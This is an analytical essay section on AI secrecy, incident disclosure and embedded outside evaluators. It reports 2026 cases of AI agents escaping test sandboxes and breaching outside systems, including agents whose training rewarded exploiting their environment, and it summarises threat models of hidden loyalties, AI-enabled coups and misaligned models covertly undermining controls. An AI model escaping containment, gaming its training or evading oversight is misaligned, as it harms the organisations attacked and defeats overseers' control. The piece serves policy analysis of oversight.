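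None of these figures directly measures how long a technique stays secret. Suppose a closed laboratory discovers a technique in January and releases a model that uses it in July, and an open model matches that model in November. The measured lag is four months. If the open developer rediscovered the technique in October, it stayed secret for nine months. If the developer rediscovered it in March but spent the following months getting enough chips, it stayed secret for only two months, and the secrecy ended before the closed model was released.

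An open model can also catch up without the technique, through more computing power, better data or distillation. Another closed laboratory may have learned the technique much earlier and told nobody, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The measured lag between closed and open models is therefore a poor guide to when a competitor with plenty of chips will know the same methods. It is still useful to a group worried about careless builders, because it estimates when those builders will be able to download an equally capable model.

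### What a few months are worth

Four months of lead time helps only if the leader spends it on safety. A leader that needs six months to test its controls will still need two more when the first follower catches up. If it puts a quarter of its effort into safety and the rest into the next model, it will do roughly one month's worth of safety work in those four months, and it will also have a more powerful system to test by then.

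OpenAI used some of the nine months before it released the largest GPT-2 to study how convincing people found the model's writing and how well software could detect it. AISI calls the gap between open and closed models "preparation time" for defenders. They can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before people can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. A few months may be enough to patch ordinary software, but not to replace physical systems.

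Rediscovering a technique doesn't teach careless builders how to use it safely. If the leading developer has used its head start to find the technique's failures and build safeguards, it can publish that work as the technique stops being secret. By then, the builders who need the safety work already have the technique, so they can't learn it from what is published. If the leading developer waits until it is certain that others have caught up, it will probably publish late, because the first to catch up may not announce it.

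## Does secrecy prevent accidents or hide them?

A closed developer can spend its lead time on safety, but outsiders can rarely see whether it does. Hibbard and Kantrowitz expected secret projects to make mistakes that outsiders would have caught, and to keep quiet about them. In 2026, AI agents from several large developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, which allows a partial test of that prediction.

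### Who knew, and when

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, since the developer or the public may have known sooner.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Late May for earlier escapes from the test environment, 20 July for the attack itself | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role, 26 August for the earlier escapes |
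| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An agent gets into Australia's Medicare portal | June | By 10 September, when the government learned of it | By mid-November |
| Google's Gemini breaches an outside system during a test | May | By September | September |

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, discovered the July attack on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, it ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had by then told law enforcement about the intrusion but still didn't know who was responsible.

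OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, apparently to ask whether it was one of the victims. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and said so publicly the next day.

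OpenAI was silent between 16 and 20 July mostly out of ignorance. Its silence about the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, an isolated test environment. The evaluation continued after an alert in June. OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report about three months after the first sighting. Kantrowitz would have recognised the pattern of insiders seeing a problem and failing to stop the project, although people in open organisations ignore alarms too.

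The delays were longer in the other cases. The Australian government learned of the intrusion into the portal for Medicare, its national health insurance scheme, at least ten weeks after it happened. Google confirmed the Gemini breach at least three months after the test. These dates alone don't show whether the developers hid the incidents or failed to notice them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its own breaches, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that they had occurred during misconfigured tests.

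There may be many more incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. But if the figure is roughly right, outsiders know about a small fraction of what has gone wrong.

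This record is a reason not to assume that a developer is careful because it is closed, but it doesn't show whether open developers do better. Meta, which releases the weights of some of its models, also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone who downloads a model and loses control of it at home may never tell anyone, so accidents with open models could be even harder to count.

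The record also doesn't test the main argument for withholding designs, which is that secrecy prevents accidents at other organisations. If OpenAI's secrecy prevented an accident by keeping a careless start-up from building the same agents, that accident wouldn't appear in the table. Secrecy could be preventing some accidents while hiding others.

### Telling people about incidents without publishing designs

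OpenAI didn't need to publish its designs to warn others. In early June, it could have announced only that its agents were getting out of their test environment and that it didn't yet know why. Hugging Face could then have watched for automated intruders, other developers could have checked their own tests, and journalists could have asked why the evaluation was still running, all without knowing the model's architecture.

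Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that one disclosure makes other developers look harder for their own problems, or makes it less embarrassing to admit them, though both companies may have been planning to disclose their cases anyway.

Outsiders mostly asked OpenAI for information about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that AI executives wanted more details of how the attack had happened, including how the system had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report. A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, outlined the questions outside investigators should answer in such cases and the access they might need. OpenAI (2026) then said that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were assessing the agents' behaviour. Their findings came out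 on the same day as the technical report, although OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything, according to a headline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Compared with these reports, the designs would most plausibly have helped critics by revealing a flaw in the training earlier. The Next Web says OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A critic who had read the whole training procedure in advance might have predicted this and warned OpenAI before the agents attacked anyone, whereas the incident report explained it six weeks after the attack.

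I would not put the chance of that very high, though.

The flaw affected only some of the training, so critics would probably have needed the individual training tasks and records of what the agents did in them, not just the design. Other parts of the failure wouldn't have appeared in a design. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but a reader of the design could not have known that they would be missing from this test or that staff would let the test continue after an alert.

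Published designs have a clearer advantage over incident reports before anything has gone wrong, because critics can look for flaws in a design before it fails. If the first serious failure of an AGI is irreparable, an incident report will come too late. The 2026 cases can't show how often critics would find a flaw that would cause such a failure in time, because the developers survived the failures in those cases and could study them afterwards.

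The two kinds of disclosure also carry different hazards. A design helps careless builders, but an account of who knew what and when is of little use to them. Incident reports can still contain dangerous details, such as the weaknesses the agents exploited, but a developer can usually omit these or withhold them until someone has fixed the weaknesses. Similarly, in aviation, accident investigators publish their findings while manufacturers keep most of their engineering drawings private.

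A developer may benefit from keeping incidents secret. OpenAI published its account in August and faced a lawsuit in November, and a company that hid similar incidents might have avoided the suit and the bad publicity. If disclosure is voluntary, honest companies may look more dangerous than secretive ones. Legal reporting duties would help, but The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

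### Secret progress and political power

Secrecy could be harmful even if a closed developer never has an accident. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a state. Coup leaders have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Replacing them with AI systems would remove this check.

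Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems which later run parts of the army or the civil service would serve that person when it mattered. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Secrecy matters most in the last two cases, because a hidden loyalty works only while nobody finds it, and exclusive access lasts only while others can't get an equivalent system.

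Proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups include audits for secret loyalties and rules against helping with coups, which developers would write into the principles their models follow. Developers would also share information about what their systems can do and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful ones. None of these measures requires a developer to publish how to build the system.

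Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes a slower route in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A company uses its best model internally before releasing it, or never releases it. If the model speeds up the company's research, the next model is better and speeds up research further. Outsiders who judge the company by its products would see little of this, and the company could gain enormous economic and perhaps political power before any government had thought about how to respond. Apollo Research also worries that a misaligned model could influence the training of its successors while few people were watching.

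It recommends extending safety policies to internal use, controlling which staff and which AI systems may use the strongest models, and giving selected information to governments. Companies and governments could also plan together for emergencies.

The first step of this argument is already happening. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. The later steps are much less certain. Several companies are making similar progress, which limits what any one of them could do alone, and a company with a powerful model still needs customers, electricity and legal permission to operate.

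Open release would make exclusive access harder to keep, but it would also give the system to people who might lose control of it or who want to attack a government, and nobody could recall it afterwards. Nor would it reliably prevent exclusive access, because a company could release last year's model and keep this year's for its own researchers, who would still have a dangerous advantage. An open model could also contain a secret loyalty that would be present in every downloaded copy, although independent researchers would at least have a chance to look for it.

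Access to a powerful system could be shared among a few independent institutions, rather than limited to one or opened to everyone. If three institutions have access, none has exclusive control, and there are only two more possible careless builders than with a single holder, rather than hundreds more. This compromise depends on the institutions being willing to check one another. Goertzel and Pitt, who distrusted self-appointed elites, would reasonably ask who chooses the institutions.

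### Letting evaluators inside

Another compromise is to let outsiders inspect a developer's work without publishing it. Anthropic already wrote model cards and risk reports that ran to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In September he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

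OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The two companies have since offered rather different terms:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator may see | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto but with narrow redactions that it can question publicly |
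| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, code and results, plus approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests | Results about released models only, with redactions |

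Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a problem because a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

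OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A six-person team from Apollo Research is to spend four months studying whether models covertly undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, was due to begin a six-week study in early December.

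Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment for the study. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see findings that the public can't.

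Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. An evaluator that hasn't seen a document may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

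Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the promise.

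Voluntary access can shrink as easily as it grows, and Amodei now wants to make it compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for a law on advanced AI, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### What an evaluator can't replace

Evaluators with good access can discover things that readers of a published design cannot. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. At OpenAI, an evaluator who could read internal alerts and talk freely to staff might have asked in June why the evaluation was continuing. One with access only to agreed models and approved employees might never have heard about the alert.

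But a company chooses its own evaluators, whereas anyone can examine a public design and pursue a question that its builders consider foolish. Six people with an agreed list of questions will miss some such questions, however good they are, and they may hesitate to offend a company whose permission they need to return. Even METR's access at Anthropic, the broadest of these arrangements, excludes model architecture. METR might detect the effects of a conceptual mistake in a new architecture through the model's behaviour, but it could not find the mistake by reading the design.

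Public criticism also leaves evidence that others can check. When an evaluator publishes a conclusion and the company removes the supporting evidence, readers have to decide whom to trust. METR's right to object to a redaction is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing, but they still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. An evaluator who finds a flaw in a confidential training method may also be unable to warn other developers who use it, whereas critics of a public design warn everyone at once.

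Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is an especially awkward limit for anyone worried about secret progress, because *AI Behind Closed Doors* was about those models. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.
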